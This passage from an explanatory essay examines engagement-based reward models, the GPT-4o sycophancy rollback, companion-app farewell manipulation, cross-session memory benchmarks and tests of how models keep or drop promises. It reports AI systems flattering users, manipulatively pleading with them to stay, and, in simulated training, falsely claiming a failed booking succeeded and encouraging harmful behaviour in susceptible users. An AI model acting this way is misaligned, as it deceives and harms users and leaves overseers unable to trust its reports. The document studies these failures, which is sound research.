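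A small language model then learned to predict the label from the reply and the conversation before it. Its score estimates

P(label = 1 | transcript so far, reply).

In most of the experiments, the reward model read only the last 256 tokens, or about 190 words, so a promise from forty messages earlier would usually be missing. Doubling this window did not make conversations longer.

Chai used these scores to choose replies, without retraining the chatbot on them. At each turn, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies and the app sent the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n selection. With 16 candidates instead of four, conversations became about 14 per cent longer, but generating the extra replies took more computation.

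The label depends on what the user does later, so it describes a history, but the score still goes to a single reply. If a user leaves because dinner is ready, the last two replies get a 0 even though they didn't cause the user to leave. Such accidents mostly average out over millions of conversations, but systematic errors don't. For example, a warm goodbye is nearly always among the last replies, so it gets a 0 however good it is.

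These labels also determine the prefix offset, which comparisons within one prefix do not. Some conversations are likely to continue whatever the bot says, and the reward model can learn which. Best-of-four selection does not use this information, because all four candidates follow the same transcript. But a policy that maximised the score over many turns could raise it by steering users into conversations that are hard to leave.

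Irvine and colleagues measured the effects in A/B tests, which randomly assign users to different versions of a product. In tests that usually lasted twelve hours, conversations were 51 per cent longer with a reward model trained on 12 million replies to predict whether the user would keep talking, and 21 per cent longer with one trained on requests for new replies. Another test followed new users for thirty days and also measured retention, the share of users still chatting on a given day. The table shows the changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

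| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Rate of requests for a new reply | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep talking | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| not request a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The reward model that lengthened conversations the most raised retention the least, by 12.1 per cent, compared with 24.7 and 30.3 per cent for two others. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the gap between the two higher figures could be chance, but the gap between either of them and 12.1 per cent is less likely to be. A few bad replies may discourage people from returning, even if they finish the conversation. The star-rating results are consistent with this explanation, since a reward model that predicted whether a reply would get at least three of the four stars made conversations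 about 10 per cent longer, while one that predicted whether it would get all four had no clear effect.

### Long sessions and return visits

A similar conflict between measures appeared in data from Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which ran from 2016 to 2019. *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor* (Brinkman and Grudin, 2024) studied the complete chat logs of 2,000 users. The 10% of users with the most sessions had shorter sessions on average, and the 10% with the longest sessions had fewer sessions.

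Brinkman and Grudin caution that this correlation does not show that long sessions drive people away. Part of it may be statistical, since a single very long session can give an infrequent user a very high average. The pattern also did not hold for every group. Users who seemed to want Zo as a friend averaged 12.2 sessions of 22.8 exchanges, while those who mainly wanted conversation averaged 4.0 sessions of 17.7 exchanges.

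Measures that all depend on the history can still encourage different behaviour when used as rewards. Suppose one user has 60 exchanges in a single night and another has five exchanges on each of twelve days. Average session length is higher for the first user, the number of sessions is higher for the second, and the total number of exchanges is the same for both.

A reward for engagement would also count hostile use of Zo as success. Over six days, more than 900 people sent it almost 200,000 messages in a coordinated attempt to make it say offensive things. Other users did little but curse at Zo, and some continued during timeouts, when it had stopped answering.

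### Thumbs-up data in ChatGPT

A thumbs-up shows a user's approval more directly than another message does. In April 2025, OpenAI used such feedback in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

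OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like a reply. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, along with changes to memory and more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

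An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply at 0.6 and a flattering one at 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them at 0.4 and 0.7. If the thumbs signal has 10 per cent of the weight, the honest reply has the higher combined score, 0.58 to 0.52. At 30 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.56 to 0.54. The flattering reply ranks first whenever the thumbs signal has more than a quarter of the weight.

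OpenAI's earlier and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. A user who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a bad business plan does so before the plan has failed, so the label can reflect anything in the transcript but not what happens afterwards.

Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, but none of those required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, and OpenAI launched the update because of their response, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test relied on thumbs feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to win approval is likely to do well on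 these measures, so the test was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, 24 April, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, it had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

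The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Slashdot's summary of the investigation, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, but managers overruled them because A/B tests showed that users kept coming back. The Decoder adds that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of success. If so, return visits, a longer-term measure, also favoured the sycophantic model, and OpenAI's reliance on short-term feedback was only part of the problem.

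After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. In August, OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) said the company cares less about time spent than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It announced reminders to take breaks during long sessions, and said OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. OpenAI also has commercial reasons to want return visits. Its post about its business model reports record numbers of daily and weekly users and describes advertising as a source of revenue.

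Some users remained attached to GPT-4o. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users still chose it each day, which Fortune (2026) estimated to be about 100,000 people. Many of them protested, partly because they found its successor, GPT-5.2, cold. They had kept returning to GPT-4o for months, which does not show whether it had served them well.

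### Learning which users to mislead

OpenAI's accounts do not isolate the effect of the thumbs data, because the update changed several things at once. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied such feedback in simulation. They trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from simulated users, then collected new conversations with the trained model and repeated the process.

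In one setting, a user asks the assistant to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Simulated users tended to give bad feedback when the assistant admitted the error. Within a few rounds of training, the assistant learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. Like the user who never sees the silent budget edit, this user cannot see what went wrong, so approval rewards the deception.

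In another setting, users talk to the assistant as they would to a therapist about temptations such as drug use. Williams and colleagues made some users susceptible, meaning those users gave good feedback when the assistant encouraged the harmful behaviour. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice.

A simplified case shows the size of the incentive. Suppose 2 per cent of users are susceptible and approve only of encouragement, while the rest approve only of honest advice. An assistant that is honest with everyone gets approval 98 per cent of the time, while one that encourages the susceptible users and is honest with the rest gets it 100 per cent of the time. The assistant recognised susceptible users from cues in the text before its reply. An assistant needs to be able to respond differently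 after different transcripts to keep promises, but the same ability makes this targeting possible.

Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up 75 per cent of the training mixture. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, however, the assistant then stopped lying about the booking but began discouraging the user from booking at all, which is harder to detect. The trained models often did no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, and any difference disappeared when 2 per cent of users were susceptible.

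No real people took part, and the researchers designed the simulated feedback so that manipulation could increase reward. They acknowledge that one of their four settings does not realistically describe all users. The experiment therefore does not show how common manipulation is in deployed assistants, but it shows that a few exploitable users can be enough for a model to learn it. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour. The models learned to manipulate in conversations of only one or two turns. Training over as many as ten turns was too unstable to show whether longer interactions make the manipulation worse.

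### Staying after saying goodbye

Real companion apps also put pressure on their users. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user in 200 short conversations on each app and sent a farewell after four exchanges. Two researchers then judged whether the companion's reply was manipulative. Typical manipulative replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, claimed to need the user or hinted at something the user would miss.

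On five of the six apps, an average of 37.4 per cent of the answers were manipulative. The rates were 59 per cent for PolyBuzz, 57 for Talkie, 31 for Replika, 26.5 for Character.ai and 13.5 for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing and belongs to a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative answers.

These figures do not show that engagement rewards caused the manipulation. Chai had the lowest rate of the five, although its researchers had described training a reward model on whether users keep talking. The bots may have changed since 2023, and best-of-four selection can only choose among replies the chatbot already writes. No one can explain the differences without knowing the companies' training methods.

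To measure the effect on people, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. The companion replied with either a polite goodbye or one of five manipulative messages taken from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The table shows the averages for three of the replies.

| Reply to the farewell | Extra time | Extra messages |
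|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

Statistical analysis linked participants' extra messages to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which the participant had sent at least one more message. In 75 per cent of them, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43 per cent of the responses were polite, as if the person did not want to offend the chatbot.

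Chai's label would wrongly favour this behaviour. With K = 2, the hint at "one more thing" would on average draw more than enough messages to get a 1, while the polite goodbye would usually get a 0. An angry "I said I'm leaving" counts as much towards the label as a friendly question. The hint also implies that something worth hearing will follow, but the label rewards it within two messages whether or not that happens.

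In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the same hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. If people had kept talking because of a growing bond, the hint's effect might have differed after the longer conversation, although ten extra minutes is little time for a bond to grow.

Measuring retention instead of session length would correct some of these errors. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one of the exchanges and asked how likely they would be to stop using such an app. On a scale from 0 to 100, the average was 46 after a neutral goodbye and 70 after the plea not to leave. After the hint it was 43, about the same as after the neutral goodbye, although people rated the hint as more manipulative. A chatbot trained on retention might therefore learn not to beg users to stay but keep teasing them with hints. These were stated intentions about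 an imaginary app, so actual retention could differ.

A reward can thus depend on the history and still fail to track trust. Suppose the user of the budget assistant comes back on Thursday. They may trust it because it kept its promise, they may be used to it, or they may want the explanation it held back when it ended the last session with "There is a problem with one of your figures, and I'll explain next time." Retention is the same in all three cases. It measures loyalty even less well, since the loyalty that matters for alignment is the assistant's loyalty to the user, and retention records only whether the user returns.

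### What behaviour can still reveal

Engagement data are cheaper and more plentiful than paid ratings, and they come from the people the assistant is meant to serve. Irvine and colleagues had 50 million partial conversations, far more data than OpenAI's contractors produced for InstructGPT. Thumbs feedback may represent a small and unusual group, because only 1 to 3 per cent of users give it, according to earlier research cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026).

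Chang and colleagues recorded the mouse movements and, through webcams, the gaze of paid workers as they asked language models about topics of their choice. Reward models that read only the text were about 55 per cent accurate at predicting which of two answers a worker preferred, barely better than chance. Adding the mouse and gaze data raised accuracy to 64 per cent. Such data could show what users think of a reply without interrupting them, but they still concern one reply at a time, and close attention may indicate either confusion or approval.

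Silence is hard to interpret too. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, consider feedback such as copying an answer. They assume that a user copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to copy, so

P(copied) = P(liked) · P(inclined to copy).

If users like an answer 60 per cent of the time and, when they like it, copy it half of the time, they copy it 30 per cent of the time. When they don't copy it, they still like it 43 per cent of the time (0.3 / 0.7). Treating every uncopied answer as bad would therefore mislabel many good ones. The method estimates both probabilities for each answer and uses them to correct the labels.

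In tests on three datasets, this correction predicted people's ratings better than treating silence as dislike. On one of them, it explained 31 per cent of the variance instead of 12 per cent. The researchers simulated the copying from existing ratings, so the assumption about why people copy was true by construction. With real users, a copying rate of 30 per cent could mean that they like only 30 per cent of the answers and copy all of those, or that they like more and copy only some. The data alone are not enough to tell which, and the proof that the method is unbiased assumes that its estimates are already correct. Treating continued conversation as approval has the opposite problem, because De Freitas and colleagues' participants often continued without liking the reply.

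Data on user behaviour may be more useful for finding harm than as a reward. OpenAI's evaluations missed GPT-4o's sycophancy, but monitoring of real use helped expose it within days. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that a month before the update, the company's leaders were already receiving emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A rater who saw a single reply from one of those conversations might have found it merely warm. Usage data can also show who is at risk. In a joint study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes, though the study did not establish that the use caused them. An engagement reward would count the same heavy use as a success.

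Retention can also reflect a breach that users discover only after they have answered a questionnaire. If the user discovers the silent budget edit a week later and stops using the assistant, retention falls. But the fall may be too small to detect. If an assistant breaks its promise to every user, one in ten finds out, and a third of those leave, retention falls by about 3 per cent, which is less than the margin of error in Chai's thirty-day test. Even a clear fall would not show which promise the assistant had broken, so someone would still have to compare what it said in one session with what it did in another.

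## Assistants that remember across sessions

The budget assistant can keep Monday's promise on Thursday only if it has a record of Monday's session. Talking to a language model doesn't change the model, so a new session normally starts with no record of earlier ones. Current products address this with cross-session memory, which is information an assistant stores from one conversation and uses in later ones.

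### Saved facts, summaries and searches

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a post from June 2026, describes three generations of memory in ChatGPT. From April 2024, the assistant kept a list of short facts, adding to it mainly when a user asked it to remember something. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process that reads past chats and writes more notes without being asked. The 2026 version keeps a broader summary and revises it as time passes, so "You're going to Singapore in July" later becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026".

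Anthropic's Claude can search a paying user's old chats on request, and it also keeps notes. In the older design, which some Enterprise customers still have, it summarises a user's chats every 24 hours (Anthropic, *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*). Anthropic announced a replacement in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. Bonifacic (2026), in *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*, dates the replacement to 25 August 2026. Claude now saves short topic files during the chat, and users can read and edit them.

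Google's Gemini began to draw on past chats for subscribers in 2025 and for free users outside Europe in February 2026 (9to5Google, 2026). Google also lets some subscribers connect Gmail, Photos and other services to Gemini.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which the system puts the stored notes into the model's prompt as text, ahead of the user's message. These notes omit most of what happened. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that memory does not retain every detail, and its *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* advises users to explicitly save anything ChatGPT must always keep in mind. Gaertner (2026) writes in *A Durable Synthesis of You* that such a log contains "less what you said than what a system decided you meant".

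The notes that assistants keep across sessions are mostly about the user. Anthropic lists the user's role, projects, contacts and preferences among the things Claude remembers. OpenAI judges memory by whether ChatGPT carries facts forward, follows preferences and stays current. Neither list includes the assistant's own commitments.

The budget promise might still be stored as a preference, such as "wants a warning before budget changes". An assistant with that note would probably flag the change on Thursday. But it could weigh the preference against the user's wish for a quick answer, whereas a promise holds until the user releases the assistant from it or something more important overrides it. The note also omits that the user may have stopped checking the figures because of what the assistant said.

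### Two inputs that can lack the promise

The assistant acts on the current transcript and its notes from earlier sessions. During training, a reward model scores the assistant's reply using an input that may differ from the assistant's. If developers train the reward model only on single conversations, its training never requires it to score a reply in light of an earlier session.

The budget example shows what follows. Raters who know about the promise favour the flagged change by a score difference of 2.0, while raters who don't know of one favour the silent edit by 0.5. Suppose that half of the Thursday sessions follow a promise, that the reference policy chooses the two replies equally often, and that the penalty weight β is 1. The formula for the best policy then gives these rates of flagging the change:

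| Monday's promise is in the input of | After a promise | Without a promise |
|---|---|---|
| neither model | 38% | 38% |
| the assistant only | 38% | 38% |
| the reward model only | 68% | 68% |
| both | 88% | 38% |

Giving the assistant a memory changes nothing in this example if the reward model lacks the same information. An assistant that kept its promises before this training would start out warning more often, but the training would still push it towards the silent edit. If only the reward model's input includes the promise, the assistant can't tell sessions where it made the promise from sessions where it didn't, so it learns to warn more often in both.

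Even with notes in both inputs, the assistant must save the promise, retrieve it and apply it. If each step independently works 90 per cent of the time, the promise takes effect in 73 per cent of cases. The assistant must also save, retrieve and apply any release from the promise. If it stored the promise but lost the release, it would keep interrupting a user who had told it not to.

### What memory improves and what it distorts

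Memory improves continuity. According to OpenAI's figures for the 2026 system, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, factual recall rose from 67.9 to 82.8 per cent in a year, and adherence to preferences from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent. Accuracy on questions where the passage of time matters rose from 52.2 to 75.1 per cent. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup". With memory, ChatGPT recommends a part that fits the user's camera instead of giving a generic checklist.

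*PersistBench* also tests whether models ignore memories when they should. Each of its 500 cases pairs a question with 4 to 16 stored notes. In 200 cases, some notes concern an unrelated part of the user's life and should not affect the answer. In another 200, the notes contain the user's beliefs or attributes, but the question calls for an objective answer. The remaining 100 questions require the notes, which shows whether a model avoids the first two problems only by ignoring memory altogether. The table gives failure rates for four of the 18 models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested.

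| Model | Unrelated memory affects the answer | Answer defers to the user's beliefs | Relevant memory not fully used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 87.5% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 59.5% | 100% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |

Across all 18 models, the median failure rates were 53 per cent for leakage of unrelated memories and about 98 per cent for deference. These figures overstate how often ordinary users would see such failures. The cases came from an automated search for ones that made models fail, and a case counted as failed if any of three answers was bad. A model with a 22 per cent chance of failing on each answer would reach 53 per cent by that rule. Still, the memories caused much of the problem, because replacing them with another case's memories cut the leakage rate by a factor of 2 to 12.

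When the researchers filtered more strictly, passing on only notes that closely resembled the question, leakage fell from 50 per cent to zero and deference from 88 to 14 per cent, but failures to use relevant memories rose from 20 to 97 per cent. Such a filter could easily discard the budget promise, since "please finish the report" doesn't resemble a note about warnings.

In *MemSyco-Bench*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven memory systems that store and retrieve notes from simulated dialogues. On factual questions, where the user's past views should not affect the answer, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74 per cent of the time without memory and 56 to 63 per cent of the time with it, depending on the system. For three of the systems, about 60 per cent of errors came after the system had found the relevant memory, so better search alone would not prevent them.

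The test most similar to a release from a promise involved preferences that the user had changed. With the smaller model Qwen3-8B, one system retrieved both the old and the new preference in 99 per cent of cases, but answered correctly in 24 per cent of those. Another system answered correctly 53 per cent of the time when it retrieved only the new preference, and 26 per cent when it retrieved both. If an earlier promise interferes with a later release in the same way, storing both will not be enough to ensure that the assistant acts on the release.

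This smaller model's accuracy on personal recommendations rose from 46 per cent with the full dialogue in its input to 55 per cent with the best memory system. The stronger DeepSeek model did best with the full dialogue. Telling it to be cautious with memories helped when a memory contradicted evidence, but reduced its accuracy on personal recommendations by 13 to 21 per cent.

### Two weeks with real users

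Both benchmarks use invented users. For *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. Each student had one continuous conversation, with an average of 90 queries. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal conflicts, with and without this history. Another model judged whether the advice suggested that the user had done anything wrong.

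A short profile of the user drawn from the conversation history often had a larger effect than the history itself. With a profile, overly agreeable advice increased by 45 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 per cent for GPT-4.1 Mini. Llama 4 Scout became 25 per cent more agreeable with the full conversation but did not change significantly with the profile. GPT-5.1 did not change significantly with either. Some of the effect does not depend on information about the user, since Llama 4 Scout also became 15 per cent more agreeable after an invented conversation.

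The students also rated how closely political explanations reflected their own views. The explanations moved towards a student's views only when the model had inferred those views correctly, and then by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

The models often used the history to please the user, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations. Jain and colleagues didn't test histories that contained a commitment, so their results don't show whether the models would also be more likely to keep their word.

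### Agents that write their own notes

Some personal agents decide what to save. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested whether a user's doubtful claim carries over into a later session through what the agent saves. In the first of two sessions, the user makes the claim over five turns. The researchers then erase the conversation but keep any notes the agent wrote, and ask three neutral questions in a new session. In one task, a user insists that throwing things away is never right for a cluttered room. The agent saves this as a preference, and when the user later asks for a guide for clients, the agent writes one telling them to catalogue everything they own.

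Mao and colleagues ran 1,600 such tasks with 16 models on two agent frameworks. Later answers relied on the claim 68.1 per cent of the time if the agent had saved it and 35.6 per cent if it had not. Agents may save the claims they already find convincing, which would exaggerate the effect of saving, but a gap of 28.4 points remained when the researchers compared runs of the same task. Newer models relied on the claim much less often overall. On one framework, the rate fell from 70.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 15.2 per cent for GPT-6 Sol. Among the newest models, a saved claim still raised the rate from 16.8 to 40.8 per cent.

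The agent also changed what the user had said when it wrote its notes. In 38.8 per cent of runs, it recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example as a settled fact. In 25 per cent, the note no longer showed that the claim came from the user. The same kind of rewriting could turn "I'll try to warn you" into a firm promise, or record a promise without showing who made it.

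The researchers tested ways to reduce one model's reliance on the claim. On one framework, having the user retract the claim in conversation lowered reliance only from 36.3 to 33.6 per cent. Asking the agent to correct or delete the note lowered it to 30.3 per cent, and telling the agent to treat every note as unverified lowered it to 27.8 per cent.

Telling an assistant to treat its notes with suspicion works better for beliefs than for promises. Beliefs should give way to better evidence, but evidence that a promise was unwise does not release the assistant from it. An assistant that is equally suspicious of all its notes may stop deferring to the user's errors but also stop keeping its own promises. To avoid this, it would have to record which notes are beliefs and which are promises.

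### Replika, GPT-4o and the company's part

Remembering past sessions cannot preserve a relationship if the company changes the model. When Luka, Replika's developer, removed erotic role play in February 2023, companions kept their names and much of their history with the user but began to refuse conversations they had previously joined in. Many users described the change as a death or a personality transplant. In March, Luka restored the earlier behaviour for people who had signed up before February.

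In *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues examined these reactions. Users who felt that their companion had become someone else were more likely to mourn it and to value the new version less. In further studies, Replika users reported feeling closer to their companion than to their best human friend, and expected to mourn its loss more than the loss of other products. These are self-reports from people who had chosen a companion app, but they suggest that users wanted the companion to keep its character as well as remember facts.

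OpenAI faced a similar reaction when it released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. One user told the company that GPT-5 was wearing the skin of a dead friend. Within days, paying users could choose GPT-4o again. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people depended on, and promised plenty of notice before any future retirement. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It acknowledged that some users would be frustrated and said it had built their feedback about GPT-4o's warmth into newer models.

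Users could hold Altman to his commitment to give plenty of notice. People can disagree about whether 15 days is plenty for someone who has used a model for more than a year, but the answer doesn't depend on anything GPT-4o wrote. If an AI companion tells a user that it will still be there next month, only the company can make that true. A reward model can give such a reply a lower score, which would at least discourage promises the assistant has no power to keep.

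If a company made no explicit promise, its duty depends partly on whether it invited trust. Kant's neighbours relied on his habits without being invited to, and some users may have relied on GPT-4o in the same way. But Gaertner points out that AI companies market memory as a way of being known, and OpenAI describes its aim as "knowing you, helping you, and doing more for you". A company that advertises a lasting relationship has less excuse for ending it abruptly than one that sells a tool.

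If one model replaces another between Monday and Thursday, it seems reasonable to expect the new model to keep the budget promise, because the user made the arrangement with ChatGPT and not with a particular version of it. The company would then have to give the new model the record of the promise. The expectation is weaker when the user changes companies, because the new company never agreed to keep the promise. This is so even if the record moves with the user, as it can with the tool Google launched in March 2026 to import memories from other assistants into Gemini.

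### Rewarding conduct over several sessions

Developers already use some signals that span sessions. Chai's thirty-day test measured whether users came back, but not why. OpenAI describes a more specific test that gives the model credit if its reply correctly uses a fact from an earlier chat. The same approach could give credit for keeping an earlier promise.

Mao and colleagues' two-session design suggests how training might work. The agent would complete a first session, write its notes and begin a second session with only those notes. The reward for the pair would be

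r(first session) + r(second session, judged with the first in view).

The assistant would then be rewarded on Thursday for saving the promise on Monday, because the saved promise allows it to give the warning. The judge would read the full first session instead of the notes, so it could penalise the assistant for failing to write the promise down. Simulated users would make this affordable, but the customer-service comparison found that they tend not to object to an assistant's mistakes.

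Real histories are hard to collect. Jain and colleagues received more than 500 responses to their screening survey, invited 80 people who met their criteria, and got usable data from 38. Companies have far more histories, but not all of them are available for training. OpenAI may use chats and memories from personal accounts if the user's settings allow it, but by default it does not train on content from business accounts. A training set built from personal accounts would contain few of the workplace projects in which promises about budgets arise.

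A company that wanted to reward conduct over six months would also have to wait six months for the first results, and it might have replaced the model by then. Mao and colleagues' test included three successive OpenAI models, all from 2026. The memory system can change too. After moving users to its new design, Anthropic gave them until 9 September 2026 to export their old memories in case anything was missing. If an assistant broke a promise after such a change, either the model or the migration might be the cause, and a single reward for the whole period could not separate the two.

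Users can also ask an assistant to forget something, but the effect depends on the product. In ChatGPT, deleting a chat may leave behind a saved memory from it, so the user has to delete both. Claude's older design removed deleted chats from its summary, but the notes in its newer design remain until the user deletes them separately. With Gemini, users may also have to disconnect the app that contains the information.

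Deleted chats leave gaps in any record that developers might train on. If the user deletes Monday's chat, where the assistant promised a warning, Thursday's silent edit looks innocent. The same edit looks like a breach if the user deletes only a Tuesday chat in which they released the assistant from that promise. Deleting the chat with the promise may not release the assistant, since the user may have wanted to protect private figures and still expect the warning. An assistant could ask about open commitments before it erases them, but a developer who finds the gap later has to leave that pair of sessions out.

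## Tests of whether language models keep, drop and release promises

An assistant with a complete record of its promises must still work out who can release it from them. Only one user has spoken to the budget assistant so far, so any release came from the person who had received the promise. In a shared team channel, a colleague of that user might write, "Don't bother flagging the changes." Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how language models respond to such messages in *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*

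### Who can end a promise

Wei and colleagues describe a commitment as ⟨A, y, φ, α⟩, meaning that agent A owes person y, the creditor, the action α once the condition φ holds. In the budget example, the assistant owes the user a warning once a figure needs changing. The people who can release the assistant from a commitment c have standing over it:

St(c) = {y} ∪ {anyone y has named to decide on c} ∪ {anyone the operator's policy allows to release c}.

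The operator is the organisation that deploys the assistant. The formula doesn't include rank, so a manager who outranks the user may have no standing over the budget promise, while a junior colleague has standing if the user has asked them to decide.

*A simple theory of promising* (Owens, 2006) offers a reason why the creditor has this power. Owens argues that people want promises partly for the authority they give, not only for information about what others will do. If you promise me a lift home, I gain the right to require it of you. I can give up that right, but a passer-by can't give it up for me. Wei and colleagues take the word "standing" partly from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who uses it for a person's position to make claims on someone else.

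Research on software agents has long distinguished release from cancellation. In *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999), every commitment also has a context, the group whose norms govern it. The debtor can cancel a commitment if the group's policies allow it, but only the creditor or the group can release the debtor. *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* describes a life cycle in which cancelling a commitment after its condition has come about violates it, whereas a release ends it without a violation. An assistant that decides by itself to skip the budget warning therefore breaks its promise, even if the user would have agreed to skip it.

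### 1,440 episodes in a team channel

Each of Wei and colleagues' episodes is a scripted workspace chat in which a team member asks the shared assistant to do something later, such as book a room once the agenda is final. The researchers wrote the assistant's promise, so it is the same in every version. In most versions, someone then tries to cancel the request. After one or twenty more steps, an automatic message says the condition has been met, and the model under test can act.

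The right response depends on who spoke and how:

| What happens after the promise | Right response |
|---|---|
| Alice, or a colleague she named to decide, cancels | Drop the promise |
| Another colleague or a bot cancels | Keep it |
| A colleague reports that Alice no longer needs it | Ask Alice |
| A colleague says the action is impossible | Check the claim |
| Alice cancels, then a colleague says to go ahead after all | Drop it |

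There are 15 such versions because the researchers also varied the speaker's rank and whether the cancellation was direct or only a hint. Combining these with two operator policies, two gaps, eight tasks and three wordings gives 15 × 2 × 2 × 8 × 3 = 1,440 episodes. The results below cover six tasks because they used the other two to tune their prompts.

A model can make two opposite errors. Unauthorized release means dropping a promise on the word of someone who lacks standing to release it, without asking the creditor. Override means carrying out a promise after a valid release. Testing for only one error would reward a model that ignores whether a release is valid, because never dropping a promise avoids every unauthorized release and dropping every promise avoids every override.

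The table shows how often six models made these errors when the operator had no policy on cancellation. The last column compares accuracy without and with a one-paragraph policy. Under this policy, only the requester or a person they name can cancel, and the model should check other cancellations with the requester.

| Model | Dropped with no cancellation | Override | Unauthorized release | Obeyed a colleague's "go ahead" | Accuracy without → with policy |
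|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 67% | 18% | 94% | 32 → 44% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 53% | 19% | 100% | 36 → 59% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 32% | 61% | 67% | 25 → 35% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 4% | 64% | 72% | 35 → 63% |
| gpt-6-luna | 36% | 21% | 58% | 72% | 29 → 49% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17% | 0% | 28% | 8% | 50 → 81% |

Qwen3.5-9B carried out the promise in 69 per cent of episodes in which the creditor had cancelled it directly. It typically acknowledged the cancellation ("Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday.") and then booked the room when the agenda became final. The larger Qwen3.8-27B never did this after a direct cancellation, but it dropped the promise 89 per cent of the time when told to by a colleague who had no authority to cancel it. In the same situation, gpt-6.1-sol dropped the promise 83 per cent of the time. Its overall rate of unauthorized release was much lower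 because it usually asked the creditor when a colleague only hinted at a cancellation or the message came from a bot.

Models dropped some promises for reasons other than the unauthorized message. Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them, so it seems to have mostly forgotten them. One task was also defective because it required the assistant to post an announcement but didn't include the text. Some models reasonably asked for the text and never posted anything. All of the promises that gpt-6.1-sol dropped without a cancellation were in this task.

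After a message from someone without standing to cancel the promise, Llama dropped it in 44 per cent of episodes with the short gap and 81 per cent with the long one, while gpt-6-luna's rate fell from 63 to 54 per cent. The fall may have occurred because a model can forget the improper cancellation as well as the promise.

### What each piece of information repaired

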